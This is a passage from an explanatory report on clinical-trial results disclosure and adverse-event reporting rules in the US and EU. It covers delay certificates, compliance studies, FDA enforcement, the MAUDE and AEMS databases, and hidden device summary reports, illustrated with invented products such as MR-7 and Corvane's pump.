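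The delay ends early, with results due in 30 days, if the FDA approves MR-7 for the use in the trial or if Merrow withdraws its application and does not resubmit it within 210 days. An FDA rejection also ends the delay if the company was seeking a new use for a product already on the market, but not if the product is new, because HHS reasoned that the company may fix the problem and try again.

The public entry shows that a company has permission to delay its results, but not the reason. NIH recognised that companies benefit from certifying at the last moment, because the two-year delay runs from the date of certification. The law set that starting point for new uses, and HHS chose to apply it to new products too. Companies can also request extensions for good cause, more than once if needed, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances. HHS must notify Congress when it grants a waiver.

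The delay can put volunteers in other trials at risk. The FDA would normally know about the liver injuries from MR-7, since companies must report serious and unexpected reactions during drug trials. But a rival testing a similar pill could enrol volunteers for up to three years without seeing the figures.

**Delayed posting** protects makers of unapproved devices at the registration stage. They must register their trials on the same schedule as drug companies, but NIH keeps the entry private until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the company agrees to earlier publication. If the FDA never approved or cleared the device, the entry would otherwise stay private for good, so HHS requires companies to release most of the same descriptive information along with the results. The public may therefore not learn of a device trial until its results come out, but can then see what the company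 set out to measure. Until the entry is public, patients looking for a trial to join and researchers planning one can't see it.

**Redaction of protocols** is the narrowest protection. A company may remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from its protocol and statistical plan before submitting them. NIH does not review these redactions in advance, much as NHTSA accepts a carmaker's bracketed crash narrative before ruling on it. Unlike a carmaker, a drug company cannot redact anything that the rule requires elsewhere, such as the outcomes or the name of the drug. Even if Merrow blacked out most of its protocol, readers would still learn of the four liver injuries. HHS expected few redactions because, in its experience, protocols did not contain proprietary information.

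### Industry's objections and the government's answers

Drug and device companies objected most strongly to publishing results for unapproved products. They argued that competitors would benefit from their work and that investors would then put less money into new treatments. Some also thought the public would gain little from learning about a product it could not buy.

HHS answered that trial volunteers do encounter unapproved products. Ethics boards and researchers need to know what happened to earlier volunteers to judge whether another trial is safe or worthwhile. HHS added that the rule required only summary tables like those already published in journal articles, and that no critic had identified specific required information that would help a competitor.

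That last point is a good answer to claims about formulas and manufacturing methods, which a table of pain scores does not reveal, but it is less convincing against the broader worry. A rival that learns MR-7 failed can avoid paying for the same mistake, and Merrow loses whatever advantage it had from being the only company to know. But the same knowledge also spares the rival's volunteers a useless or harmful trial. No rule can protect those volunteers and preserve all of Merrow's advantage, so the certified delay is a compromise.

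The companies also raised legal objections based on the laws that protect business information. HHS replied as follows:

| Objection | HHS's answer |
|---|---|
| FDA rules protect unapproved products' data | Those rules cover the FDA's own records, and companies send this information to NIH |
| The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information | An exemption permits secrecy but does not require it |
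| The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to release such information | It allows releases that the law authorises, and under *Chrysler v. Brown* a valid regulation can provide that authority |
| Publication takes companies' property without compensation | Companies could not reasonably expect secrecy, given the 2007 Act, the 2014 draft rule and years of public debate |

The last answer follows the reasoning in the *Monsanto* pesticide case. HHS also argued that the public health benefits counted in its favour and that nobody had identified a particular trade secret that the rule would expose. The government did not need to prove that trial results were never confidential, because Congress had authorised their publication.

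Some critics proposed narrower rules, such as publishing results only for products that companies had abandoned, which would have cost the companies less. HHS rejected this idea because only the company knows whether it has abandoned a product, and companies often shelve a drug and later revive or sell it, so the results could stay hidden for years. The Final Rule makes public the kind of abandoned-drug data that Public Citizen failed to get in 1999, but only for newer trials and only in summary.

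Another proposal would have let companies redact their results or report only the most important outcomes. HHS refused because selective reporting was the problem the registry was supposed to solve. It also refused to give researchers extra time to publish in a journal first. The journal editors had already said they would not treat tables on ClinicalTrials.gov as prior publication.

### Fuller reports in Europe

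The European Medicines Agency publishes much longer documents than the American registry does. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the agency releases the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine across the EU. A single report can run to thousands of pages and explains in detail how the company ran the trial and analysed the data. The policy also covers applications that the agency refuses or that companies withdraw.

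Companies anonymise the reports to protect patients and propose commercial redactions, which the agency can accept or reject. This is stricter than the American treatment of protocols and takes more work. The agency suspended most publication under the policy in 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It continued to release reports on COVID-19 products and resumed wider publication in 2023, starting with medicines containing new active substances.

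Policy 0070 gives readers far more detail about a trial than the American registry does, but only after a company has applied to the agency. If Merrow abandoned MR-7 without applying anywhere, the agency would release nothing under the policy, while the American rule would still require Merrow to post its results tables.

The EU has a separate system for registering trials. Its older register began accepting summary results in a new format in 2013. According to NIH, the European Medicines Agency described the required data as "substantially aligned" with those on ClinicalTrials.gov. The register's successor, the Clinical Trials Information System, opened in January 2022. Companies use it to apply for permission to run a trial in the EU, and the public can search part of what they submit. Companies generally have to post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, along with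 a version for lay readers. The United States decided not to require a lay version.

At first the new portal let companies postpone the release of important documents for years, in some cases until seven years after the trial had ended. These deferrals were complicated to administer and made the portal less useful to patients and researchers. The agency abolished them for new applications in June 2024 and, in exchange, shortened the list of published documents. Companies can still redact confidential passages, and some early-phase trials keep a fixed delay. Publishing fewer documents sooner is probably better for safety, because a warning is most useful while other trials are still enrolling.

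### The FDA's rejection letters

Trial results do not include the regulator's assessment of them. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining its concerns, which may be about safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. For decades the agency generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so the public relied on the company's account. FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared letters with press releases in *The BMJ* in 2015 and found that companies had left out most of the agency's reasons.

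In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, including some about products it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

The letters partly make up for a weakness in the certified delay. If the FDA rejected MR-7 because of the liver injuries, Merrow could still hold back its trial tables for the rest of the two years. Doctors and rival researchers could learn of the injuries from a published letter long before then, unless the FDA redacted the relevant passage.

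## Whether trial disclosure rules are obeyed and what they changed

In April 2026, nine years after the Final Rule took effect, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the disclosure law had no results submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov. Compliance was almost certainly worse in the law's early years, but it's hard to say how much worse, because researchers have counted different trials in different ways.

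### Compliance since 2008

*Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell et al., 2015) used registry data to identify 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were probably covered by the disclosure law. Sponsors posted results within a year of the trial's end for 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%.

Those percentages understate how well companies complied. Sponsors did not yet have to post results for unapproved products, and the registry did not reliably show which trials this applied to. After checking a sample by hand, Anderson and colleagues estimated that about 80% of industry-funded trials and about half of NIH-funded trials had posted results or had a legal reason not to.

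*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the first trials to come due under the Final Rule. By September 2019, 4,209 trials should have reported results. Sponsors had submitted results for 1,722 of them (41%) within the one-year deadline and for 2,686 (64%) in total. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows, so many of the late results arrived within about two months of the deadline. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

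In this study, companies had about three times the odds of complying that universities had, and sponsors that ran many trials had about 12 times the odds of small sponsors. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that Anderson's team and DeVito's both found lower compliance among trials funded by the US government than among those funded by industry. These results don't fit the usual picture of a drug company hiding a failure. A large company has staff whose job is to meet reporting deadlines, which a university researcher often lacks.

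| Count | Trials included | Results within a year | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 that ended from January 2008 to August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Number and years not published | Not published | 70.4% |

The last column is not a reliable trend, because the share of trials with results "at any time" depends on how long the sponsors have had to report. A trial due in August 2019 was about a month overdue when DeVito and colleagues collected their data, whereas one due in 2018 has now had eight years to report. The law also changed between the first two counts, extending the reporting duty to trials of unapproved products.

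Lawful delays also complicate checks on compliance. Suppose Merrow, the fictional maker of the back-pain pill MR-7, has certified a delay. A registry search for trials that ended more than a year ago and have no results will include the MR-7 trial, although Merrow has broken no rule.

Counts of missing results can differ even when they are from about the same date. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* compares the FDA's figure of 29.6% with an independent tracker's estimate that only 21.5% of due results were missing. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the way Congress wrote the law, because officials may have to search a trial's files to learn whether the law applies to it.

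That tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, comes from DeVito's colleagues at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science. It lists trials by sponsor with the number of days each is overdue, ranks the sponsors, and estimates the fines the US government could have imposed. The institute set it up because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The institute was still updating the list weekly in November 2026.

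These figures count only results posted to the registry, and some of the missing results are in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law did not cover. Researchers had posted summary results for 46% of the trials and published articles on 69%. Articles only partly make up for missing registry results, because researchers can leave out the outcome that failed, as the antidepressant trials showed.

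Posted results can also leave out the comparison between treatments. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 2,823 late-stage trials that aimed to show one treatment was better than another and had posted results by June 2015. Half gave an estimate of the difference between treatments or a test of its significance. The rest gave only each group's results, so readers had to make the comparison themselves.

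### From reminder to fine

The FDA can take four steps against a sponsor that doesn't report.

| Step | What the sponsor faces | How many so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | An e-mail asking it to check its trials | More than 2,200 recipients on 30 March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | A letter about a named trial, with 30 days before the FDA looks again | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Formal notice | A public finding that it broke the law, with 30 days to correct the violation | At least 10 since 2021 |
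| Fine | Up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day after the 30 days, before adjustment for inflation | None |

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the FDA sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years. The pace has increased, since a records request found only 58 between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS. But 232 is still very few when a single batch of e-mails concerned more than 3,000 trials.

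Cases can move slowly. The Canadian company Duchesnay tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, on pregnant adolescents. In June 2022 it entered results into the registry's private submission system but never completed the process, so the results were not made public. The FDA sent a pre-notice nearly four years later, in March 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and another company, Addex, received formal notices in October.

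The eight earlier recipients listed on the FDA's page of formal *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices were two doctors, a foundation and five companies, none of them among the largest drug makers. Six of the eight have a response letter on file. The FDA said in 2024 that the first five cases had been resolved, and the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) calls the notices highly successful in a white paper. Formal notices therefore seem to work, at least on the few sponsors that get one.

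The threat of a fine is less convincing. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA said it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" if a sponsor corrects nothing within 30 days of a formal notice, as RAPS reported. The six response letters came between three and a half and ten months after the notices. None of those sponsors paid a fine, though some may have sent their results before the letters came.

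UAEM petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start imposing fines. The FDA (2024) refused both requests, though by then it had published all its past pre-notices, as UAEM also wanted. It explained that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential files by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must also prove the violation, offer a hearing before an administrative judge and defend its case in up to two appeals. It would rather spend the staff time on work that does more for public health.

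This fairly describes the cost of one case, but it is a weak argument for never bringing one, because a few fines in clear cases might persuade thousands of other sponsors to check their records. The FDA also told UAEM that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations of the registry rules. That is hard to reconcile with 29.6% of results missing, unless the sponsors it inspects are unusually careful. They may well be. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* notes that companies must certify their compliance when they file certain applications to sell a product, and that knowingly filing a false certificate is a crime. A university that never applies to sell a product does not face this check.

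### The messages of March 2026

The FDA tried to avoid checking trials one at a time by sending reminders. It searched the registry for trials that the law probably covered, that were more than a year past their primary completion date and that had no results posted. It then sent automated e-mails to everyone responsible for those trials and left them to work out whether they had broken the law.

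Citeline, which sells trial-disclosure services, warned that the FDA's search for missing results appeared to have caught some trials with valid delay certificates and others whose results were still in quality review. The FDA was cautious, saying only that the recipients of its e-mails "do not appear" to have submitted results or may not have finished the review. A mistaken e-mail takes a sponsor an hour or two to check, which seems acceptable if the e-mails also reach sponsors that had forgotten to submit.

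How well reminders work depends on why sponsors miss the deadline. A reminder can help a researcher who forgot, but it won't do much to a company that has decided to hide a failed trial. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment is rare and blame staff turnover, unclear responsibilities and sponsors that no longer exist. Lawyers quoted by Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, add that some sponsors don't know about the duty. Lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in the innocent explanation, but DeVito's finding that small sponsors do much worse than large ones supports it.

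TranspariMED expected the e-mails to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results, and it planned to request the list of recipients and check how they responded. Others were less hopeful. Christopher Morten, a law professor who worked on UAEM's petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines.

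Pressure from outside government has had a small effect so far. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the Oxford tracker to contact 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Several improved notably, but others got worse.

Europe has similar problems. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites a study finding that half of all European medicine trials breached a new transparency law. The European Medicines Agency announced measures in July 2026, after 20 health groups complained.

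Sponsors do better with the studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. RAPS reported in July 2026 that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. The FDA knows exactly which studies to expect from each company, which may explain much of the difference.

### *Seife v. HHS* and the older trials

HHS exempted a trial if it ended before 18 January 2017 and the product was unapproved at that point. The sponsor never had to post the results, even if the product went on sale a year later.

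The exemption left out some of the most useful evidence. A company has to test a drug before the FDA can approve it, so the exempt trials included some that had helped to justify selling drugs that millions of people may now take. Charles Seife sued with Peter Lurie, who had led the FDA's comparison of rejection letters with press releases. They argued that the Act itself required sponsors to report these trials once the FDA approved the product. In February 2020 a federal court in New York agreed.

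The consultancy Certara explains that after the ruling, registry entries that had complied with the rules could be in breach. The ruling therefore changed which trials a compliance study should count, five months after DeVito and colleagues had collected their data. Sponsors still don't have to report a trial that ended before the 2017 date if the FDA has never approved the product, so the public may never see most of the results for these abandoned drugs.

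### Did the results become more honest?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, around when the registry opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

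Registration is a plausible cause, because a researcher who has publicly named the primary outcome can't easily replace it with whichever measurement turned out best. Some of the later trials did show benefits on other outcomes.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had to beat a higher standard. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry co-funding nor the use of placebos explained the drop, but they had no group of unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. The study also provides little evidence about compulsory publication of results, which came eight years later.

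*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but were funded by different companies. A drug looked more effective when its own maker had funded the trial, and much of the gap seemed to come from unpublished trials. The gap shrank as registration requirements spread. A general improvement in medicine would not obviously explain the shrinking gap, because it should affect the same pair of drugs equally whoever funds the trial.

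Turner repeated the antidepressant study in 2022 with four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials to be positive. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15, compared with three of 36 in the original study, and six had no article. Journal articles exaggerated the drugs' benefit by about half as much as before.

Researchers still often switched outcomes after registering their trials. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%). They could assess the effect of the change in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

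Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) then tried to correct outcome switching as it happened, in the *COMPare* project. They checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. In 58 they found outcomes missing or added without explanation, and they wrote to the journal each time. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Registration had made switching easy to detect, but editors who had promised to enforce good reporting were often unreceptive when told about it.

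### Rivals, sponsors and the cost of disclosure

Drug companies had warned that compulsory publication would help their competitors and discourage investment. They were right that competitors learn from each other's failures. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) tracked what companies did with their own drugs after a competitor abandoned one. If the two drugs treated the same disease and used the same technology, the news more than doubled the chance that a company would drop its own project. Companies seem to have concluded that the approach didn't work, since having one fewer rival would otherwise have been a reason to continue. The study covered news of failure in general, not the effect of the disclosure law, so it shows that the information is valuable to rivals but not how much of it the law supplied.

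In *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?*, Aghamolla and Thakor (2022) found that private drug developers became more likely to list on the stock market once the 2007 Act made them disclose their trials. Staying private helps a company keep secrets, and the law reduced that advantage. The finding is some evidence against the claim that disclosure would frighten investors off, though a company that sells shares has not necessarily increased its research.

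Neither study measured whether disclosure rules deter companies from starting risky trials, which was the industry's main warning, so that objection is unresolved.

Bad trial results can hurt a company. Shares in Addex fell 53.3% in a day in April 2024 after its epilepsy drug failed in a trial of 110 patients, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. But investors learned of the failure without the registry, and a results table posted there a year later would have added only detail. The registry matters more for private companies and for smaller trials that nobody announces.

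Disclosure can also hurt one sponsor without hurting medicine. Suppose MR-7 fails, and two rivals are each about to spend $20 million on a trial that gives a similar pill to 200 people and a placebo to another 200. If the similar pill injures livers at the same 2% rate, the two trials would cause about eight liver injuries. If the rivals read Merrow's results and cancel, they prevent those injuries and save $40 million. Merrow is worse off only relative to its competitors, which keep money they would have wasted.

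Merrow would have a stronger complaint if MR-7 had partly worked and a rival had used the results to design a better trial. Patients would probably gain, but Merrow would have paid for the research. Rivals also sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from such results. A company that cancels its trial of a similar pill won't find out whether that pill would have worked.

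## How adverse-event reports reach the FDA's public databases

Merrow's trial gave MR-7, the invented back-pain pill, to 200 people. If the pill causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, the trial had about a 2% chance of including even one case. But if a million people later take MR-7, about 100 of them will have the reaction. To find harms like this, the FDA relies on reports filed after a product goes on sale. It receives over two million a year about medical devices alone, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

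### A report about a drug

Suppose the FDA has approved MR-7, with a label that warns of raised liver enzymes, a possible early sign of liver damage. On 1 June a doctor phones Merrow to say that a patient on MR-7 is in hospital with liver failure. The doctor had no legal duty to call, but Merrow must now report the case to the FDA.

The deadline depends on whether the event was serious and whether the label already mentioned it. Under *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), serious events include deaths, immediate threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the label omits it or lists only a milder or vaguer version. In an example close to this case, the regulation treats the death of liver tissue as unexpected if the label mentions only raised enzymes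 or hepatitis. The regulation gives companies 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, so Merrow has until 16 June.

Merrow can't wait to find out whether the pill caused the event, because the duty covers any adverse event associated with the drug, "whether or not considered drug related". The main exception is events in post-approval studies, which need an urgent report only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. Merrow must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns.

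If the label had already listed liver failure, Merrow could have taken much longer to report the case. Companies report other events every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Quarterly reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, and annual reports are due 60 days after the anniversary of approval. A report of a known side effect can therefore take about four months to reach the FDA when a drug is new, and about 14 months when it is older. This delay is reasonable for a single case, since doctors already have the warning, but it is more of a problem if a known side effect suddenly becomes more common, for example because of a bad batch.

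### A report about a device

Reports of device injuries often reach the FDA less directly. On 3 March 2026 Corvane's infusion pump gave Thomas Hale ten times his intended dose of morphine, and he stopped breathing. That counts as a serious injury because it threatened his life. Unlike the doctor who phoned Merrow, the hospital is legally required to report the injury, but only to Corvane, and it has ten working days, until 17 March, to do so. According to CustomsMobile's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, a copy of the regulation, hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but report serious injuries to the FDA only if they don't know who made the device. The FDA may therefore learn of Mr Hale's injury only from Corvane.

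Corvane has 30 calendar days to report the event after learning of it. If the hospital writes on 17 March, the report is due by 16 April. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a company to report when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The company must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again, so some near misses are reportable.

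Suppose the nurse, Ana Reyes, had noticed the wrong rate and stopped the pump in time. Corvane would still have had to report the malfunction if it had heard about it. But the hospital would have had no duty to tell Corvane, because hospitals only have to report deaths and serious injuries.

The eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* says a device can "contribute" to an injury through user error, so Corvane can't avoid reporting by blaming Reyes for pressing the key twice. It also can't claim that head office never heard about the injury, because the 30-day reporting period starts when any employee learns of a reportable event. But the definition of a hospital excludes a doctor's own office, so a doctor who used the pump there would not have to report anything.

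The deadline shortens to five working days if the FDA has asked for urgent reports, or if the company realises it must act to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". If Corvane's head of engineering decides on Monday 30 March that every P2 pump needs new software, the report is due the following Monday. Unless the FDA has asked for urgent reports, the shorter deadline applies only if Corvane judges that its own product poses such a risk.

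| Who must report | What | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Serious and unexpected event | 15 calendar days | FDA |
| Drug company | Other adverse events | Quarterly for three years, then yearly | FDA |
| Hospital | Death linked to a device | 10 working days | FDA and manufacturer |
| Hospital | Serious injury linked to a device | 10 working days | Manufacturer, if known |
| Device maker | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days | FDA |
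| Device maker | Event that calls for urgent action, or that the FDA has asked about | 5 working days | FDA |

### Coding the event

Corvane describes the event in words and chooses standard codes for it, which let the FDA and outside researchers sort reports without reading each one. The FDA's 2025 lists have nearly 900 codes for device problems and over 1,100 for what happened to the patient. The agency's reporting system accepts codes devised by an international group of regulators, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System*.

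The choice of code can hide a fault. Corvane could put its keypad bug under either of two real codes, "Computer Software Problem" or "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings". The second would make the event look like the nurse's mistake, and a researcher searching for software faults would miss it.

Other device problem codes give almost no information. In openFDA's counts from September 2026, "Insufficient Device Problem Information" appeared 17,981 times. "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" appeared 15,295 times, more often than "Computer Software Problem".

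### What the public can read

The FDA publishes device reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE. Where it redacts a passage, it leaves a marker: "(b)(4)" for business information and "(b)(6)" for personal information, after the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Using the field descriptions in the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, Corvane's report would come out roughly like this:

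| Detail | Public version |
|---|---|
| Thomas Hale's name and date of birth | Removed |
| His age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity | Visible, unless they would identify him |
| Eastmere General Hospital | Name removed; the type of place and the state can appear |
| Ana Reyes | Name removed; "nurse" visible |
| Corvane, the P2 model and the lot number | Visible |
| The pump's serial number | Removed |
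| The account of what happened | Visible, apart from redacted passages |
| Corvane's code | Removed if it is a trade secret |
| Dates of the event, of Corvane's learning about it and of the FDA's receiving the report | Visible |
| The 9,000 pumps in use | No field for this |

The drug rule bars the FDA from releasing "geographical identifiers", whereas device reports can show the state, which makes a patient easier to identify. The drug rule also bars the FDA from releasing the names of patients, health professionals and hospitals. Companies replace each patient's name with a code before they send the report. Patients can ask the FDA for the unredacted information about themselves in a device report.

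The product's name stays visible because it is neither secret nor private. Corvane prints it on the pump, and hospitals need it to tell which pumps to check.

The maker's name is usually there too. But MAUDE leaves out any field the reporter did not fill in, and a patient may know a device's brand but not its maker. Companies sometimes receive complaints about devices they did not make and must forward them to the FDA, so the company that sent a report may not be the device's maker.

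The hospital has much stronger protection. FindLaw's *What information from the reports do we disclose to the public?* lists the few cases in which the FDA may name a hospital that has reported: when it tells the manufacturer about the report, when it takes legal action over a failure to report, and when it informs certain officials and committees of Congress. This difference seems sensible, because a hospital that reports a faulty pump is describing someone else's product and might report less if every report made its name public.

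### A report is not an admission

Corvane has to report Mr Hale's injury before it knows for certain that the pump caused it. A cautious lawyer might want to wait until the investigation is over, since a patient could present the report in court as an admission of fault. The FDA recognised that companies would be reluctant to report if they feared prosecution or liability, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013).

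Under both the drug and device rules, a report does not necessarily mean that the company or the FDA has concluded that the product caused the harm, and the company "need not admit and may deny" that the report is an admission. This remains true when the FDA publishes the report. Corvane can therefore report the injury in April and still argue in September that its pump worked properly.

This protection is much weaker than the limited immunity pilots get for reporting to NASA, since Mr Hale can still sue and the FDA can still take action over the pump. But the public loses very little, because readers can see the report and the company's name either way. Some companies add their own disclaimers, and the FDA's archive of device reports from 1984 to 1996 includes a separate file of them.

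### From quarterly to daily publication

For years, the public could see new reports of adverse drug events only once a quarter, when the FDA updated the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In August 2025 the agency switched to daily updates (HealthDay, *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events*, 2025). In March 2026 it launched a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS).

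FAERS had already been updating daily for about six months, so the FDA overstated the improvement for drugs when it promoted AEMS as publishing "in real time, rather than quarterly". AEMS was a bigger change in other ways. Morgan Lewis notes that users can sort reports and turn them into charts, which MAUDE did not allow, and that AEMS goes back to 1986, while MAUDE covers only the last ten years. The seven older databases had cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years.

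AEMS did not take over all seven databases at once:

| Older database | What it covers | Move to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biological medicines, cosmetics | At launch, March 2026 |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal food | At launch |
| VAERS | Vaccines | AEMS displays the reports; the FDA runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | Planned for May 2026 |
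| HFCS | Human food and dietary supplements | Planned for May 2026 |
| CTPAE | Vapes and other tobacco products | Planned for May 2026 |

It isn't clear that the device reports moved to AEMS on time. Chen (2026) wrote in an industry guide from early June that AEMS had replaced MAUDE. But in July the FDA still wrote on its device data page that MAUDE's contents "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. The FDA's page is the better evidence, so the move had probably not finished by July. The FDA updates MAUDE monthly.

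Publishing reports faster also leaves less time to check them. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that the FDA had not explained how it would assess the credibility of reports it publishes in real time. The FDA did not promise much checking under the older system either. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* quotes the agency's warning that drug reports reflect "only the reporter's observations and opinions".

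Privacy may be the greater risk. AEMS uses AI tools to help redact reports, and if one misses a patient's name, anyone could copy it before the FDA notices.

Daily publication also speeds up only the last step. It makes no difference to reports that companies send late, or that the FDA receives but doesn't publish.

### Six million hidden records

From 1997, the FDA let some device makers stop filing individual reports of certain problems it already understood well. Under this programme, called alternative summary reporting, a company instead sent a spreadsheet every quarter with one line for each event. Serious injuries qualified, but deaths generally did not, except for some sudden deaths among people with certain heart valves.

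The idea was reasonable from the FDA's point of view, because its reviewers learn little from repeated reports of the same stapler jam. A spokeswoman said the programme had let the agency "more efficiently review adverse events", according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

But a surgeon choosing a stapler needs to know that there have been a thousand jams, and for about 20 years the FDA did not publish the spreadsheets. The agency says their format was incompatible with MAUDE. The usual reasons for secrecy do not seem to have applied. The spreadsheets listed the manufacturer, brand, model, date and type of problem, which MAUDE already showed for other events. They contained no patients' names, and no written accounts that might reveal trade secrets.

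In 2019 KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, revealed that companies had filed at least 1.1 million reports through the programme since 2016, including more than 480,000 in 2017. MAUDE has about 939,000 device records for 2017, so roughly a third of that year's reports were not public.

The FDA had already begun to change the programme in 2017, when it revoked most of the exemptions and told the companies that kept theirs to file a public companion report giving the total number of events in each spreadsheet. Anyone could request the details under the Freedom of Information Act, but a response could take up to two years.

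After the investigation, the FDA formally ended the programme in June 2019 and revoked the remaining exemptions. It also released the spreadsheets going back to 1999, which contain over six million records. Some of these are updates to earlier reports, so the number of events is lower, but the release was still far larger than the total the journalists had found for recent years.

The records are now public but still not easy to use. They do not appear in a MAUDE search, so a surgeon has to know that they exist and download a separate file for each year. Adding them to MAUDE's totals can also count some events twice, because the companion reports cover the same events.

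### The summaries that remain

The FDA still accepts summary reports through its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which lets companies group similar malfunctions. Citeline's *MDR Reporting* traces the idea to an agreement between the FDA and the industry over the fees that device companies pay the agency, and says the program would cover makers of most devices.

These summaries appear in MAUDE, which is an improvement on the old programme. The FDA has also added fields showing whether a report is a summary, how many events it covers and which exemption allowed it. A reader who finds one Corvane report can therefore check whether it describes one faulty pump or 50.

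That works only if companies fill in the fields properly. The 2026 study in *The BMJ* that found nearly 12,000 uncounted events also found that many summaries contained very little explanation. According to Kenner, 57% used the code for an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Companies had also come to rely more on summaries. More reports are now visible, but doctors cannot learn from many of them what went wrong.

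### Late reports

A study in *The BMJ* in March 2025 measured how long manufacturers took to report. Alexander Everhart of Washington University and his colleagues looked at more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports covered 88,448 devices from 3,028 manufacturers. For each one, the researchers compared the date on which the company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They could do this because MAUDE publishes both dates. BMJ Group gives the results:

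| Time from company to FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

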